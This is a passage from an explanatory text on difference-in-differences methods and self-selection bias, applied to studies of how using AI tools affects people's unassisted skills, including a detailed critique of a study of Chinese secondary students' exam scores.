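The more people know about their own scores when they choose, the stricter the theorem's conditions on those scores. Parallel trends can fail even when people choose based only on fixed traits. If a harder second test lowers weak accountants' scores by 3 points and strong accountants' by 1, and only the strong ones subscribe to the chatbot, the estimate of the chatbot's effect will be 2 points too high.

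The requirement that the effect of a bad year last in full is hard to believe for test scores, because every test includes some luck. It is more believable for quantities that drift without returning to a norm, as some prices do. The same requirement applies when people choose the tool based on the gains they expect, if they form those expectations from recent results.

If researchers place no limits on how people choose whether to use the tool, parallel trends requires that everyone's score would have changed by the same amount without it. Researchers can easily check this condition in the comparison group, whose scores without the tool are on record. The condition is false if, for example, some non-users improved by 5 points and others declined by 3.

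A particular adoption rule can satisfy parallel trends by coincidence. Ghanem and colleagues simulated people who adopt when this year's outcome plus a discounted forecast of next year's is low. The bias was always zero when shocks never faded. In one version of the simulation, it was also zero for a few exact combinations of discounting and shock persistence. Researchers can't justify a study by such a coincidence, which is why the theorem covers every rule that uses the same information.

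The results also apply when a hospital, firm or state chooses for its people. American states expanded Medicaid for several reasons, and Ghanem and colleagues cite a survey by Sommers and Epstein in which governors named their residents' health as one of them.

### Learning, waiting and effort

Marx and colleagues model how sensible people who think ahead would choose whether to adopt a treatment, then work out whether parallel trends holds. Their simplest case has an outcome with two values, such as passing or failing a test. Suppose 100 accountants take a test, and the 40 who fail all adopt the tool while the 60 who pass do not. Those who failed can only stay the same or improve, and those who passed can only stay the same or get worse. If 10 of the 40 would have passed the next test without the tool, the adopters' pass rate would have risen by 25 percentage points anyway. If 6 of the 60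 would have failed, the others' pass rate would have fallen by 10 points. The difference-in-differences estimate would then be biased upward by 35 points. Parallel trends holds here only if nobody's result would have changed without the tool.

People can also react to earlier results by learning from them. An accountant who is unsure how good she is may take a poor score as a sign that she needs help. Marx and colleagues show that this generally breaks parallel trends, because her choice again depends on the score that serves as her baseline. Trying a tool out of curiosity is less of a problem, since she does not yet know how either year will turn out. Parallel trends can also hold if she keeps the tool after learning how useful it is, as long as using it tells her nothing about how well she does without it. That condition may fail for AI tools, because someone who watches a chatbot find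 errors she missed also learns about her own skills.

Adopting a tool is sometimes hard to reverse, which gives people a reason to wait. Waiting does not in itself break parallel trends. But if a hospital that cannot return detection software waits to see how its doctors perform without it, and buys it when they do badly, the estimate has the same bias as in the example of the accountants' bad autumn.

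People also choose how much effort to put in, and researchers usually cannot observe it. Parallel trends then requires that any changes in effort would have affected the scores of adopters and non-adopters equally. Marx and colleagues consider this especially unlikely when effort changes how much the tool helps. Effort probably does change how much a chatbot helps, since a student can read an explanation closely or just copy the answer.

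### Job training and Medicaid again

Ghanem and colleagues use a version of the bias formula that researchers can apply to real data:

Bias = (r − 1) × (gap in outcomes before adoption) + (gap in later surprises)

A "surprise" is the part of a person's later outcome that nobody could have predicted from earlier information. The gap in surprises between adopters and non-adopters is zero unless people knew something about the future when they chose. The other term uses the whole gap in observed outcomes because the formula applies one rate of fading to everything that separates a person from the average. If part of the gap is permanent, only the rest fades. Suppose adopters start 10 points behind, 5 of them permanent and 5 due to a bad spell that ends. The bias is +5, and the formula gives the same result with the full gap of −10 and r = 0.5.

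They tested the formula on the employment programme that LaLonde had studied, where a randomised experiment gives the right answer. In the experiment, the training raised yearly earnings by $1,794. A difference-in-differences comparison of the same 185 trainees with 15,992 people outside the experiment gave $3,621, about twice as much. In 1975, before the training, the trainees had earned on average $12,119 less than the comparison group.

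To guess r, Ghanem and colleagues measured how far earnings differences had persisted in the years before the training and within the comparison group. Over the three years from 1975 to 1978, the two estimates were 0.60 and 0.70. If surprises did not differ between the groups, these rates imply that the method overstates the gain by about $4,800 or $3,700. If surprises favoured the comparison group as much after the training as before it, the overstatement falls to about $2,800 or $1,600. The actual overstatement was $1,827. The formula gets the direction right under both assumptions, but the size it predicts depends heavily on the assumption about surprises.

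Adjusting for age, schooling, marital status and ethnicity halved the starting gap to about 6,100 dollars and cut the overstatement to 642 dollars. The two groups' earnings had changed by nearly the same amount between 1974 and 1975, so checking earlier years would not have revealed the problem.

In the Medicaid data, states that expanded the programme had 53.7 fewer deaths per 100,000 adults before the expansion than other states. Differences in death rates last much longer than differences in earnings, so r is close to 1. But if the gap closed by just 5 per cent in a year, the bias would be +2.7 deaths per 100,000, about as large as the estimated effect of −2.6. After Ghanem and colleagues adjusted for counties' population, income and unemployment, the starting gap shrank to 3.5 deaths, and closing it by 5 per cent would cause a bias of only 0.2. The remaining risk is that states foresaw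 changes in their death rates. Ghanem and colleagues think this unlikely if the changes come from things like bad weather and outbreaks of disease, which are hard to predict a year ahead.

A large difference in starting scores is therefore a warning sign, even though parallel trends allows it. If AI users at a firm score 2 points below non-users before adoption, and the gap would have shrunk without reversing even if nobody had adopted the tool, that shrinkage can add at most 2 points of bias. If they score 20 points below, a small error about how much of the gap would have persisted can create a bias larger than any plausible effect on skill.

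### Adoption dates inferred from people's work

Adoption dates can introduce bias even if people choose to use AI for harmless reasons. Researchers often don't know when someone started using AI, so they infer the date from the person's work. In a 2025 article in *Science*, Kusumegi and colleagues asked whether researchers post more preprints (papers put online before journal review) once they use large language models. They dated each researcher's adoption from the first month a detector flagged at least one of that person's abstracts as AI-assisted.

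*Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet, 2026) shows that dating adoption from a person's first flagged paper after ChatGPT's release produces an apparent rise in output even when there is none. Suppose the detector flags each paper at random with a probability of 20 per cent. Someone who posts one paper in a month has a 20 per cent chance of a flag that month, and someone who posts five has a 67 per cent chance. The month of "adoption" therefore tends to be a busy one, while the earlier months since ChatGPT's release, which must be free of flags, tend to be quiet.

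For a researcher who averages one paper a month, with the ordinary random ups and downs, their formulas give these expected numbers:

| Month | Papers |
|---|---|
| Just before the first flag | 0.8 |
| Of the first flag | 1.9 |
| Any later month | 1.0 |

Output seems to rise by 25 per cent from the month before and stay at the higher level, but the only change is that the researcher's later months no longer have to be free of flags.

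Renault and colleagues simulated 100,000 authors whose output never responded to anything and found a statistically significant gain in 99.8 per cent of cases, compared with 4.9 per cent when they assigned adoption dates at random. They then rebuilt the original study from public records and found that output rose by about 43 per cent after adoption. The rise was about 45 per cent when they replaced the detector with the words "data", "paper" or "find", and about 35 per cent when they flagged papers at random. When they applied the original detector to the years before ChatGPT existed, they found a rise of about 12 per cent.

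More advanced estimators did not help, because the mistake is in the adoption date. Renault and colleagues conclude that this design would show a rise in output whether or not language models changed it. They do not conclude that the models leave output unchanged.

A study of skill could go wrong in the same way. Suppose a college tests its students every month without AI, and each student has always failed one test in five. A researcher dates each student's reliance on AI from their first failed test. Every student then has a failure rate of zero before that date and 20 per cent after it, so AI seems to have weakened their skills. Dating adoption from the first suspiciously good essay would instead make AI seem to improve their skills, because none of the earlier essays was good enough to raise suspicion. Yao's Codeforces study avoids this mistake by dividing everyone's record at the same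 date, ChatGPT's release. Using login records or subscription dates would also avoid it, but wouldn't remove bias from people's reasons for subscribing.

### Letting someone else set the date

Researchers can best avoid self-selection when the people whose skills they are measuring don't decide when to start using the tool, as when an employer sets the date for each office. Individual bad luck then matters less, because it mostly cancels out in the average of a large office. But the same bias returns at the office level if a manager picks offices after a bad quarter, so researchers need to find out how the employer chose the order. An order based on when old software contracts expire is much safer than one based on performance.

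The bias is also smaller if the employer chose the rollout order long before the tool arrived. Suppose an office got an early date because its scores were 5 points below normal, and 60 per cent of any shortfall remains a year later. If the tool arrives two years after that choice, the office is only 1.8 points below its norm on the last test before the tool. The bias over the following year is then about +0.7 points, instead of the +2 it would have been if the tool had arrived immediately.

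Randomizing the order in which offices get the tool, as in the proposed study of twelve hospitals, is better still. The expected gap between early and late offices is then zero, so it doesn't matter how long shocks persist. Ashenfelter called for randomization at a meeting in 1974 and recalls that the proposal was very controversial. With only a few offices, the early ones can still differ from the late ones by chance. And once the last office has the tool, no comparison group remains, so the study can miss a slow loss of skill.

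Employers can encourage use at random even when they cannot withhold a tool or their staff can buy one themselves. Suppose the accounting firm offers a free subscription to a random half of its accountants. Of those with the offer, 60 per cent use a chatbot, compared with 20 per cent of the others. A year later, the accountants with the offer score 1.2 points lower on average. If the offer affects scores only by changing who uses a chatbot, and discourages nobody from using one, the average effect of chatbot use on those the offer persuaded is −1.2 ÷ (0.6 − 0.2) = −3 points.

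The 20 per cent who would have used a chatbot anyway do not contribute to this estimate, and they may be the people who rely on it most. An offer that comes with a training day would also break the condition if the training taught some accounting. Because the offer changes the behaviour of only 40 per cent of people, the firm needs about six times as many accountants as it would if everyone used a chatbot only when offered one.

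### Comparing everyone who has access

Researchers who cannot randomise can compare everyone who had access with everyone who did not, whether or not they used the tool. Suppose only one of two offices can subscribe to the chatbot. In both offices, a bad year has left 40 per cent of the accountants 5 points below their norm, and they will recover fully by the next test. In the office with access, exactly those accountants subscribe, and the chatbot lowers their scores by 3 points each.

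Comparing subscribers with their own colleagues again gives +2, but comparing whole offices gives −1.2, the correct average effect of access. Recovery raises both offices' averages by 0.4 × 5 = 2 points, and the chatbot lowers the first office's average by 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, so the estimate is 0.8 − 2 = −1.2. Dividing by the 40 per cent who used the chatbot gives an effect of −3 on users, provided it did not affect their colleagues. The method works because the second office also has people who would have subscribed, and they recover too. The estimate would be wrong if the first office got access because it had more people in trouble.

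Marx and colleagues describe a method that doesn't need a second office. If nobody used the tool at the first test, and the average score of all staff would have stayed the same without it, the average effect on adopters is the change in the overall average divided by the share who adopted. Suppose the accountants' average falls from 66 to 64.8 and 40 per cent have subscribed. The effect is −1.2 ÷ 0.4 = −3, whatever their reasons for subscribing. But if the second test were also 1 point harder, the average would fall to 63.8 and the estimate would be −5.5, even though the tool's effect was still −3. Dividing by the share of adopters magnifies every other influence on the scores, so the method suits a stable test over a short period better than exams that change over several years.

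### Comparing people with the same past score

When researchers have only records of people who chose for themselves, they often compare adopters with non-adopters who had the same score before. In its simplest form, this subtracts a share s of the starting gap instead of all of it:

Estimate = (A₂ − C₂) − s × (A₁ − C₁)

We can estimate the share s from the data by measuring how well earlier scores predict later ones among people with the same adoption status. Difference-in-differences assumes s = 1. If people decide whether to use the tool based on their last score and nothing else that predicts the next one, comparing adopters and non-adopters with the same last score gives the right answer, but difference-in-differences does so only when s is 1.

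Matching people on their first score can bias a comparison that would otherwise be unbiased. Suppose strong accountants with a steady level of 70 adopt the chatbot, weaker ones with a level of 60 do not, and shocks fade completely by the next test. Difference-in-differences is correct here because the two groups differ only in their steady level. A researcher who matches people on a first score of 65 picks strong accountants who had a bad day and weaker ones who had a good day. Without the chatbot, they would score 70 and 60 on average on the next test, so the matched estimate of the chatbot's effect is 10 points too high.

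Several earlier scores for each person are much more useful than one because they help separate a steady level from a bad day, but they do not reveal a coming change in workload. In *The Pre-Program Earnings Dip and the Determinants of Participation*, Heckman and Smith (1999) studied a job training programme in which a large experiment showed what the people who chose to join would have earned without it. They found that difference-in-differences did not produce credible estimates and that controlling for past earnings was not enough. Changes in labour force status, such as from working to looking for work, explained participation better than changes in earnings did. Heckman and Smith removed much of the bias by using this information to compare participants with people who had been about as likely to join.

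For AI tools, the equivalent would be to record changes in people's circumstances as well as their scores. A firm could note who had just changed teams, taken on more cases or returned from leave when they first used the chatbot, and compare them with non-users who went through the same change at the same time. This comparison would still not account for anything only the employee knew, such as a plan to resign.

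## Adoption at different times: the study of Chinese secondary students

People who decide for themselves whether to use a tool also start on different dates, which economists call staggered adoption. This causes a problem even when their reasons for starting are unrelated to their skills, because the ordinary fixed-effects regression estimates the effect on late adopters partly by comparing them with early adopters, whose skills the tool may still be changing.

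### How early adopters distort the comparison

Suppose two equally large offices of the accounting firm test their staff without AI before a chatbot arrives and again in three later periods. Everyone's scores would stay level without the chatbot. The early office starts using it in period 1 and the late office in period 3. The harm grows with use.

| Effect of the chatbot on the average score | Before | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
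|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early office | 0 | −2 | −4 | −6 |
| Late office | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

Between periods 2 and 3, the late office's average falls by 2 points, and so does the early office's, because its staff are still losing skill. The difference between these changes is zero, so the chatbot seems to have done the late office no harm. Parallel trends holds, since neither office's scores would have changed without the chatbot. The error comes from using people who already have the chatbot to estimate what would have happened without it.

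Fitting the regression with person and period effects to these numbers gives β = −1. The true average, over the four cases in which an office had the chatbot, is (−2 − 4 − 6 − 2) ÷ 4 = −3.5. The economist Andrew Goodman-Bacon explained such gaps in *Difference-in-Differences with Variation in Treatment Timing* (2021). He proved that the regression estimate is a weighted average of all the simple difference-in-differences comparisons between groups with different adoption dates. The two offices allow two comparisons:

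Early office minus late office, before the late office adopts: −3 − 0 = −3

Late office minus early office, after the early office adopts: −2 − (−3) = +1

The −3 is correct, because the early office lost an average of 3 points over periods 1 and 2 while the late office stayed level. The +1 is wrong. The late office lost 2 points in period 3, but the early office fell 3 points further, from an average loss of 3 to a loss of 6, so the late office seems to have gained 1 point. The two comparisons have equal weight in this example, so the estimate averages to −1. In general, the weights depend on the sizes of the groups and when they adopt.

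The regression estimate can even have the wrong sign. If the early office had lost 10 points by period 3 instead of 6, β would be +1, although the chatbot had lowered everyone's scores.

The problem disappears if the chatbot lowers every user's score by the same number of points from the first day, because the early office's scores are then stable by the time the late office adopts. But skills usually fade, or fail to form, over months. A large group that never adopts makes the error smaller, because comparisons with that group receive much of the weight.

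### One effect for each adoption cohort and month

Several newer methods avoid the faulty comparison. Callaway and Sant'Anna proposed a widely used one in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods* (2021). Researchers first sort people by adoption cohort, the month g in which they first used the tool. For each adoption cohort and each later month t, they then calculate a separate effect:

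Effect(g, t) = (average change from month g − 1 to month t in adoption cohort g) − (average change over the same months in the comparison group)

Month g − 1 is the last month before adoption. The comparison group includes only people who do not have the tool in month t, so the early office can never serve as a comparison for the late one.

Researchers must choose whether to compare adopters with everyone who has not adopted yet or only with people who never adopt. In the example, the late office can serve as the comparison for the early office in periods 1 and 2, which correctly gives estimates of −2 and −4. In period 3 both offices have the chatbot, so the method gives no estimate unless the firm has another office that never gets it. People who never adopt remain available for comparison to the end, but they may be unusual when nearly everyone else has adopted. People who will adopt soon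 may be more like the adopters, but their number shrinks every month.

Finally, researchers average the separate effects. With a third office that never adopts, the overall average in the example is −3.5, which is correct. Averaging by time since adoption gives −2 in the first period of use, −4 in the second and −6 in the third. The −4 and −6 come from the early office alone, because no other office has used the chatbot that long. If early adopters differ from late ones, an effect that seems to grow with use may partly reflect who adopted early.

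The effects of generative AI are likely to be uneven because the tools keep changing. A pupil who started in 2022 had a much weaker homework solver than one who started in 2025, and the early starter's tool also improved every few months. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) give this as a reason for using Callaway and Sant'Anna's method in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, their study of Chinese secondary students. It is the longest and largest study so far of how pupils' own use of AI affects their unassisted performance.

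### What happened to homework and exam scores

The study covers 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 at nine schools in one county in central China, about 90 per cent of the county's secondary students. In late June 2025 the local education bureau surveyed them about when they had first used generative AI and how many hours a week they used it. The bureau also supplied their scores on monthly closed-book exams over 30 months of school, starting in September 2022. The records cover only each student's current school, so students in grades 9 and 12 have three school years of scores and the others have one or two.

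Almost no students reported using AI in 2022, but about 80 per cent did by June 2025. Adoption sped up in September 2024 and January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released new models. Strömberg and colleagues rescaled all scores so that 100 is the average among students who were not yet using AI. A reported fall of 20 per cent therefore means 20 points on this scale, not a fifth of each student's own score.

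The researchers found large changes after students started using AI. The figures below compare users with students who never adopted it.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of AI use |
|---|---|
| Homework score, 6 to 10 months after starting | +18% |
| Time per homework assignment, 6 to 10 months after starting | −19 minutes, from about 64 |
| Monthly closed-book exams, 6 to 10 months after starting | −20% |
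| Monthly closed-book exams, all months after starting | −13% |
| High-school entrance exam, two years or more after starting | −24% |
| College entrance exam, two years or more after starting | −18% |

Exam scores barely fell in the first month, kept falling for about six months and then levelled off. The ordinary fixed-effects regression estimated an average loss of 10.4 points over all months, compared with 13.5 using Callaway and Sant'Anna's method, so it missed nearly a quarter of the loss. The error is much smaller than in the two-office example, probably because a fifth of the students never adopted.

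Most users seem to have had AI do their homework. Non-users generally took at least 50 minutes per assignment. Among students who had used AI for more than five months, 81 per cent finished in under 50 minutes, got high homework scores and did badly in exams. Users who still took 50 to 65 minutes got better homework scores than non-users and similar exam scores. Their earlier exam scores had been about average, so they do not seem to have been stronger students. The researchers warn against reading the link between homework time and exam scores as cause and effect, so these results do not establish that AI is harmless for students who keep working. Students chose how long to work after they had adopted AI, and those who kept working longer may have had stricter parents or known better how to learn with a chatbot.

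The loss averaged 27 per cent in politics, geography and history, 22 per cent in mathematics and the sciences, 17 per cent in English and 9 per cent in Chinese. Students who used AI for an hour a week or less lost 5 per cent, and those who used it for five hours or more lost 30 per cent. This does not show that each extra hour does harm, because heavy and light users may respond differently to the same amount of use. Students also reported their hours at the end of the study, when some may have been relying on AI because they had already fallen behind.

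Students in the top third at the start lost 24 points, and those in the bottom third lost 16. Part of this gap arises because the top third had higher scores to begin with. If scores roughly followed a bell curve, the top third started at about 111 points and the bottom third at about 88, so they lost about 22 and 18 per cent of their starting scores. Measured this way, strong students still lost more, but the gap is about half as large.

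### How alike users and non-users were

These estimates depend on the roughly 5,000 students who never adopted AI. Since four out of five of their classmates did, they might be unusual. Strömberg and colleagues compared them with the adopters on starting exam score, grade, sex, ethnicity, family income, parents' work and other traits. All the differences were below about 0.1 standard deviations, less than the 0.25 that is commonly used as a warning threshold.

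The researchers could nevertheless predict who would adopt. Boys were 2.5 percentage points more likely to adopt than girls, and students in grades 9 and 12, who were preparing for entrance exams, were less likely to adopt than others. Compared with students in the bottom third of starting scores, those in the top third were 3 points more likely to adopt, and those in the middle third were 3 points less likely. Students in the top third also started two to three months earlier. Students whose families earned 5,000 to 10,000 yuan a month were 11 points more likely to adopt than those from the poorest families. However, the income records look unreliable, because they put about half of all families below 500 yuan (roughly 70 dollars) a month in a county where output per person is nearly 6,000 dollars a year.

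Small fixed differences like these would not bias the estimate. More importantly, the two groups' scores were moving together before adoption. In the ten months before students started using AI, their average exam scores were within about 0.2 per cent of those of never-adopters in the same school, grade and month, and the gap hardly changed. This rules out two kinds of self-selection that can reverse the sign of an estimate. Adopters' scores would have fallen before the start date if students had turned to AI after a run of bad marks, and risen if students who were already improving had adopted first.

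The researchers also repeated the analysis with a larger comparison group that included students who had not adopted yet. The results and margins of error for exams, homework scores and homework time match the main ones to two decimal places. Adding thousands of students to the comparison group should have changed the figures at least slightly, so both calculations may have used the same students by mistake. If so, the check does not ease the concern that the never-adopters were unusual.

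### Start dates from memory

The month each student started using AI comes from the survey, which teachers sent through class chat groups. Students had to recall dates up to almost three years earlier. Teachers told them to look up the registration dates in their AI apps first, but the researchers could not check whether they did. Henkel (2026), in *Does AI help with homework but harm exam performance?*, names this reliance on students' own reports as a limitation, along with the indirect measure of homework time and the scant information about exam quality.

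Strömberg and colleagues consider two kinds of mistake in the start dates students reported. If students reported a date later than the true one, their scores would have started falling before the reported date, and they did not. If students reported a date that was too early, for example because they had registered months before using the app seriously, the full loss would take longer to appear, but its final size would be right. This could make a sudden loss look gradual. If every student lost 20 points as soon as they started, but half dated their start five months too early, the average loss would be 10 points for the first five months and 20 after that.

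A third possibility is that students chose which adoption date to report because of their marks. A student who can't remember when she first used a chatbot may pick the term when her marks started to fall. Her scores would then be steady before the reported date and fall after it, whatever the cause. Dating researchers' adoption of AI from their own papers similarly produces an apparent effect even when there is none.

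Some of the earliest adoption dates look doubtful. One cohort of students reported starting in October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Scores from 2022 exist only for students who were in grades 9 and 12 in 2025, so these early adopters were in grade 7 or 10 when they started, aged about 12 or 15. OpenAI's models were banned in mainland China, though some students reached them through virtual private networks. Doubao, one of the most popular tools among students in the study, came out in August 2023. Other text generators existed in 2022, so some of the dates may be right.

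Yet students who reported such early starts had the largest losses. In early 2023, five months after starting, they had lost about 25 per cent, while students who were five months into using AI in June 2025 had lost about 16 per cent. The loss for the October 2022 starters also shrank over time, and the researchers suggest that students or teachers gradually adapted. This may be true, but it is hard to see why the weakest and least accessible tools would have done the most damage. If some of those students were not using AI in 2022 as they reported, something else lowered their scores.

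This problem hardly affects the main estimate of −20, because few students adopted before 2024, but it matters a good deal for the two-year estimates, which come entirely from students who reported starting by June 2023. App companies' login records would show whether those students started when they said they did.

### Trouble that starts at the same time as AI use

Steady scores before adoption don't rule out a shock in the same month a student starts using a chatbot, such as losing interest in school, falling ill or getting a first smartphone. In the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, Gabriel Demombynes gives the example of parents who leave to work in another part of China. Their children often do much worse at school, and a child left alone with homework might well turn to a chatbot.

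Strömberg and colleagues answer that shocks this large are very rare. They took students who were not using AI and compared each one's score with the average 7 to 11 months later. If illness or family trouble often cost students 20 points, some non-users should have lost as much, above all in 2022 and 2023, when most students were still non-users. The paper reports only five such losses. The accompanying chart's caption gives a slightly different count, 4 falls of 12 points or more in 212,370 comparisons.

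This is a strong argument against shocks as the whole explanation, and it also limits how much of the loss they could explain. For shocks to account for 5 of the 20 points, half of all adopters would need to have suffered a lasting 10-point setback just as they started using AI. The World Bank commentary also concludes that shocks played at most a minor role and that the true effect could be somewhat smaller than the estimate.

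The argument is weaker if the data leave out students who had serious trouble. The observation counts in the paper imply that every student has a score for every monthly exam, over up to 30 months. Teenagers normally miss some exams, so either every absent student sat the exam later, or someone filled in the missing scores, or the data include only students with complete records. In the last case, students who were ill for weeks or stopped coming to school would be missing, and large falls among non-users would look rarer than they are.

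Other changes could also build up gradually and only after adoption, as when a student slowly gives up on school. The survey did not measure motivation, phone use or time spent on games, so the researchers cannot separate changes in these from the effect of AI.

### Easier exams and affected classmates

Teachers wrote and marked the monthly exams, so they might have made them easier as more of their students fell behind. The researchers therefore looked at exams that were the same for all the county's students in a grade. The loss among users in grades 9 and 12 settled at about 23 per cent, close to the main result. This shows that the loss does not come from differences between teachers' exams, but using common exams can't correct for students' reasons for adopting AI.

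To look for spillovers, the researchers tested whether never-adopters did worse as more of their classmates started using AI. Going from no classmates using AI to all of them using it was associated with a fall of 1.1 points, which could be due to chance (margin of error −3.3 to +1.1). For the share of users in the whole school grade, the estimate was a fall of 0.9 points (−5.6 to +3.8). Any spillover on classmates therefore looks small compared with the 20-point loss. The test could not detect a spillover that reached every class in the county equally, because the regression removes changes that all students share.

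### The entrance exams

China's entrance exams are much harder to manipulate than monthly tests. The Zhongkao, at the end of grade 9, decides which high school a student attends, and the Gaokao, at the end of grade 12, decides college admission. Outside experts write the papers while living in a closed facility, and two graders mark each answer without knowing whose it is. Because the stakes are high, low effort is also unlikely to explain a low score.

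The entrance exams are weaker evidence about AI than the monthly ones, however, because each student takes an entrance exam only once or twice. The researchers first compared users with non-users in the same class who had the same background and earlier exam score, and found that users scored about 5 per cent lower on both entrance exams. This comparison passed a placebo test, since the two groups had done equally well on the Zhongkao in 2022. The researchers then used difference-in-differences, with the monthly exam just before adoption as the "before" score and the entrance exam as the "after" score, and found an average loss of 7 per cent on each entrance exam.

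The second approach also assumes that, without AI, both groups would have coped equally well with the change from monthly exams to entrance exams. Monthly exams cover recent lessons and often resemble the homework, while entrance exams cover several years and mix topics. If the students who were drawn to AI would have coped worse with this change anyway, the estimate would include that difference. The researchers couldn't check whether the two groups' scores had followed similar trends before adoption.

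The losses of 18 and 24 per cent apply only to students who had used AI for two years or more. Riley (2026), in *The Penalty Students Pay for Using AI*, writes that "overall student performance" fell by 24 per cent on the high-school entrance exam. But the average loss among users was 7 per cent, and the average across all students would be smaller.

Strömberg and colleagues attribute the slow build-up to what the exams cover. A student who started using AI in January 2025 did poorly on that spring's material but had learned the earlier material normally. To check whether this accounts for the size of the loss, suppose a student loses 20 points on everything taught after adoption, and the exam covers three school years evenly. A student who started two years before the exam would lose 20 × 24/36 ≈ 13 points, and one who started 33 months before, the earliest possible start in the data, would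 lose 18. The estimate of 18 for the college exam is at the top of this range, and the estimate of 24 for the high-school exam is above it.

The excess could mean that losses compound, because a student who missed last year's algebra also learns less from this year's lessons. It could also mean that the earliest adopters were different. Every student took the entrance exam in June 2025, so the study does not track how anyone's score on it changes with longer AI use. It compares students who reported starting long ago with students who reported starting recently, and the early group is small, contains more strong students and gave the least reliable dates. The harm may plausibly take two years to emerge, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence for a loss on the monthly exams.

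### Is a loss this large believable?

A fall of 1.4 standard deviations would take an average student to about the 8th percentile. Demombynes calls this extraordinarily large for education research and compares it with a study of AI tutoring in Nigeria, which found a gain of 0.31 standard deviations. The randomised trial of a course tutor at an American university found a loss of 0.37.

Strömberg and colleagues point out that part of the difference comes from how they measure the loss. They average each student's marks over seven to nine subjects, and averages vary less between students than marks in one subject do, so the same fall is a larger number of standard deviations. For mathematics alone the loss is 0.84 standard deviations, which is still very large and would take an average student to about the 20th percentile. They also divide by the spread of scores over the whole study, which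 makes the loss look smaller because that spread includes the extra variation that appeared after some students began using AI. Measured against the spread in September 2022, the loss on the monthly exams would be 1.8 to 2 standard deviations.

The percentage loss is close to the 17 per cent that Bastani and colleagues found in Turkey after a single session with an ordinary chatbot. The figures measure rather different things, because the Turkish pupils were tested on one topic they had just practised.

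The lost study time seems too small to explain the lost marks. Users saved 2.2 to 2.8 hours of homework a week, or 5 to 6 per cent of the 42 to 44 hours these students spend learning. The researchers argue that homework teaches more per hour than most study because students have to recall and apply what they have learned, and that students who outsource weekend homework probably outsource weekday tasks too. Both arguments are reasonable, but the study did not measure work outside the weekend assignments.

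It is also odd that nobody seems to have raised the alarm. The researchers calculate that AI lowered the county's average exam score by 3.4 per cent over the two school years to June 2024, and by 9.9 per cent by June 2025. They suggest that teachers missed the change because each sees only one subject, and a student's score in one subject falls by 20 per cent quite often even among non-users, in about 4 per cent of monthly observations. But a teacher with 55 students would see dozens of them decline in the same year, which is much harder to overlook than a single student's decline.

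No critic has yet shown that the result is wrong, and the direction of the effect fits other evidence. In the October 2026 version of their trial, Contractor and Reyes found that gains from AI lasted among students who used it as a tutor and faded among those who had it write for them. Self-selection can't easily explain the whole loss, because scores were steady before adoption and large falls were rare among non-users. The size of the effect is much less certain, because the estimate is based on one county, self-reported start dates and a data set with some puzzling features. It needs a replication in which researchers can check when students started using AI.

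### Pupils and trained workers

The study used monthly exams, which test what teachers have just taught, so its result is mostly about skills that never formed. A student who has AI do the homework on quadratic equations is more like Jonas, the new programmer, than Marta, the experienced radiologist.

Homework also has a different purpose from paid work. Teachers set it for the effort it requires, not because anyone needs the answers, whereas a support agent's reply has to solve a customer's problem. Customers' reactions may help explain why the agents in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study seemed to learn from the assistant's suggestions, while most of the Chinese students seem to have learned little from answers they only copied.

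The neuroscientist Jared Cooney Horvath, whom Rogelberg interviewed about the study, argues that tools that save experts effort are unsuitable for people still becoming experts. He traces the problem to the "teaching machines" of the 1920s and 1950s, on which pupils did well until they had to answer without the machine. If he is right, the Chinese result gives an accounting firm more reason to worry about its trainees than its senior staff. The study supports his view only indirectly. Students in grades 7 to 9 lost 24 per cent and those in grades 10 to 12 lost 17, but teachers told the researchers that older students had more supervised work and stricter limits on AI, so the difference may not be due to experience.

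The same records could show whether AI also weakened skills that students already had, because the entrance exams cover material that many students learned before they adopted AI. If students who started using AI in January 2025 did worse than non-users on topics they had learned in 2023, that would be deskilling in the strict sense. If they did worse only on topics from spring 2025, they would have missed new learning but kept what they already knew.

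## Testing the assumption and bounding the error

One of the best reasons to believe the Chinese result is that users' and non-users' exam scores had moved together for ten months before the users started. Economists routinely run this check, but it is weaker than it looks. They can also calculate how large a violation of parallel trends would overturn a result.

### The event-study plot

Suppose the accounting firm's two offices had taken the same unassisted test each December for four years before one of them adopted the AI tool in January 2025.

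| December test | Adopting office | Comparison office | Gap | Gap compared with 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 68.5 | 62 | 6.5 | +0.5 |
| 2022 | 69 | 63.5 | 5.5 | −0.5 |
| 2023 | 71 | 65 | 6 | 0 |
| 2024 (last test before the tool) | 70 | 64 | 6 | 0 |
| 2025 | 66 | 63 | 3 | −3 |

An event-study plot shows the last column over time, usually with a margin of error around each point. The last test before adoption is the reference, so its point is zero by definition. The points before it show the pre-trend, and the points after it are the estimated effects. The −3 is the same difference-in-differences estimate as before.

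If the adopting office had instead been losing a point a year relative to the other, the earlier values would be +3, +2, +1 and 0, and a −1 in 2025 would continue the same trend. Roth (2024) notes that economists find a plot more convincing when it jumps or bends close to adoption, because a steady drift cannot produce that shape. This makes gradual deskilling harder to show, because a skill that fades by a point a year produces only a gentle bend, which may take several years to stand out from chance variation.

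Event-study estimates for the periods after adoption can show changes over time that a single average hides. *Harvesting Differences-in-Differences and Event-Study Evidence* (Abadie, Angrist and colleagues, 2025) examines American states that began to let one spouse divorce without the other's consent. A single estimate for all later years suggests that the reform had little effect on divorce, but the event-study plot shows about 0.3 more divorces per 1,000 people in the first seven years and eventually about 0.4 fewer. Skills could follow a similar path if staff did badly in their first months with a tool and then adjusted.

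### What flat earlier scores leave open

Similar trends before adoption support the parallel trends assumption, but the assumption is about what would have happened after adoption without the tools. Parallel trends can hold before adoption and fail afterwards, or the reverse, according to the documentation of did, a software package for these calculations.

Similar earlier trends do not rule out a shock that arrives at the same time as the tool. If the manager who trained the accountants retired in the month the tool arrived, the table above would look the same. The Polish authorities suspended bowel cancer screening within weeks of the detection software's arrival, and ten years of steady detection rates beforehand would not have separated the effects of the two events. Similar earlier trends also failed to reveal the bias that Ghanem and colleagues found in the employment programme LaLonde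 had studied.

A longer record before adoption helps with some of these worries. Development Impact, a World Bank blog, argues that ten more periods of earlier data are reassuring mainly because a difference in trends would have had more time to emerge. But the extra data do not help if the reason for adopting is new, such as a workload that is about to double.

### Why the usual test misses so much

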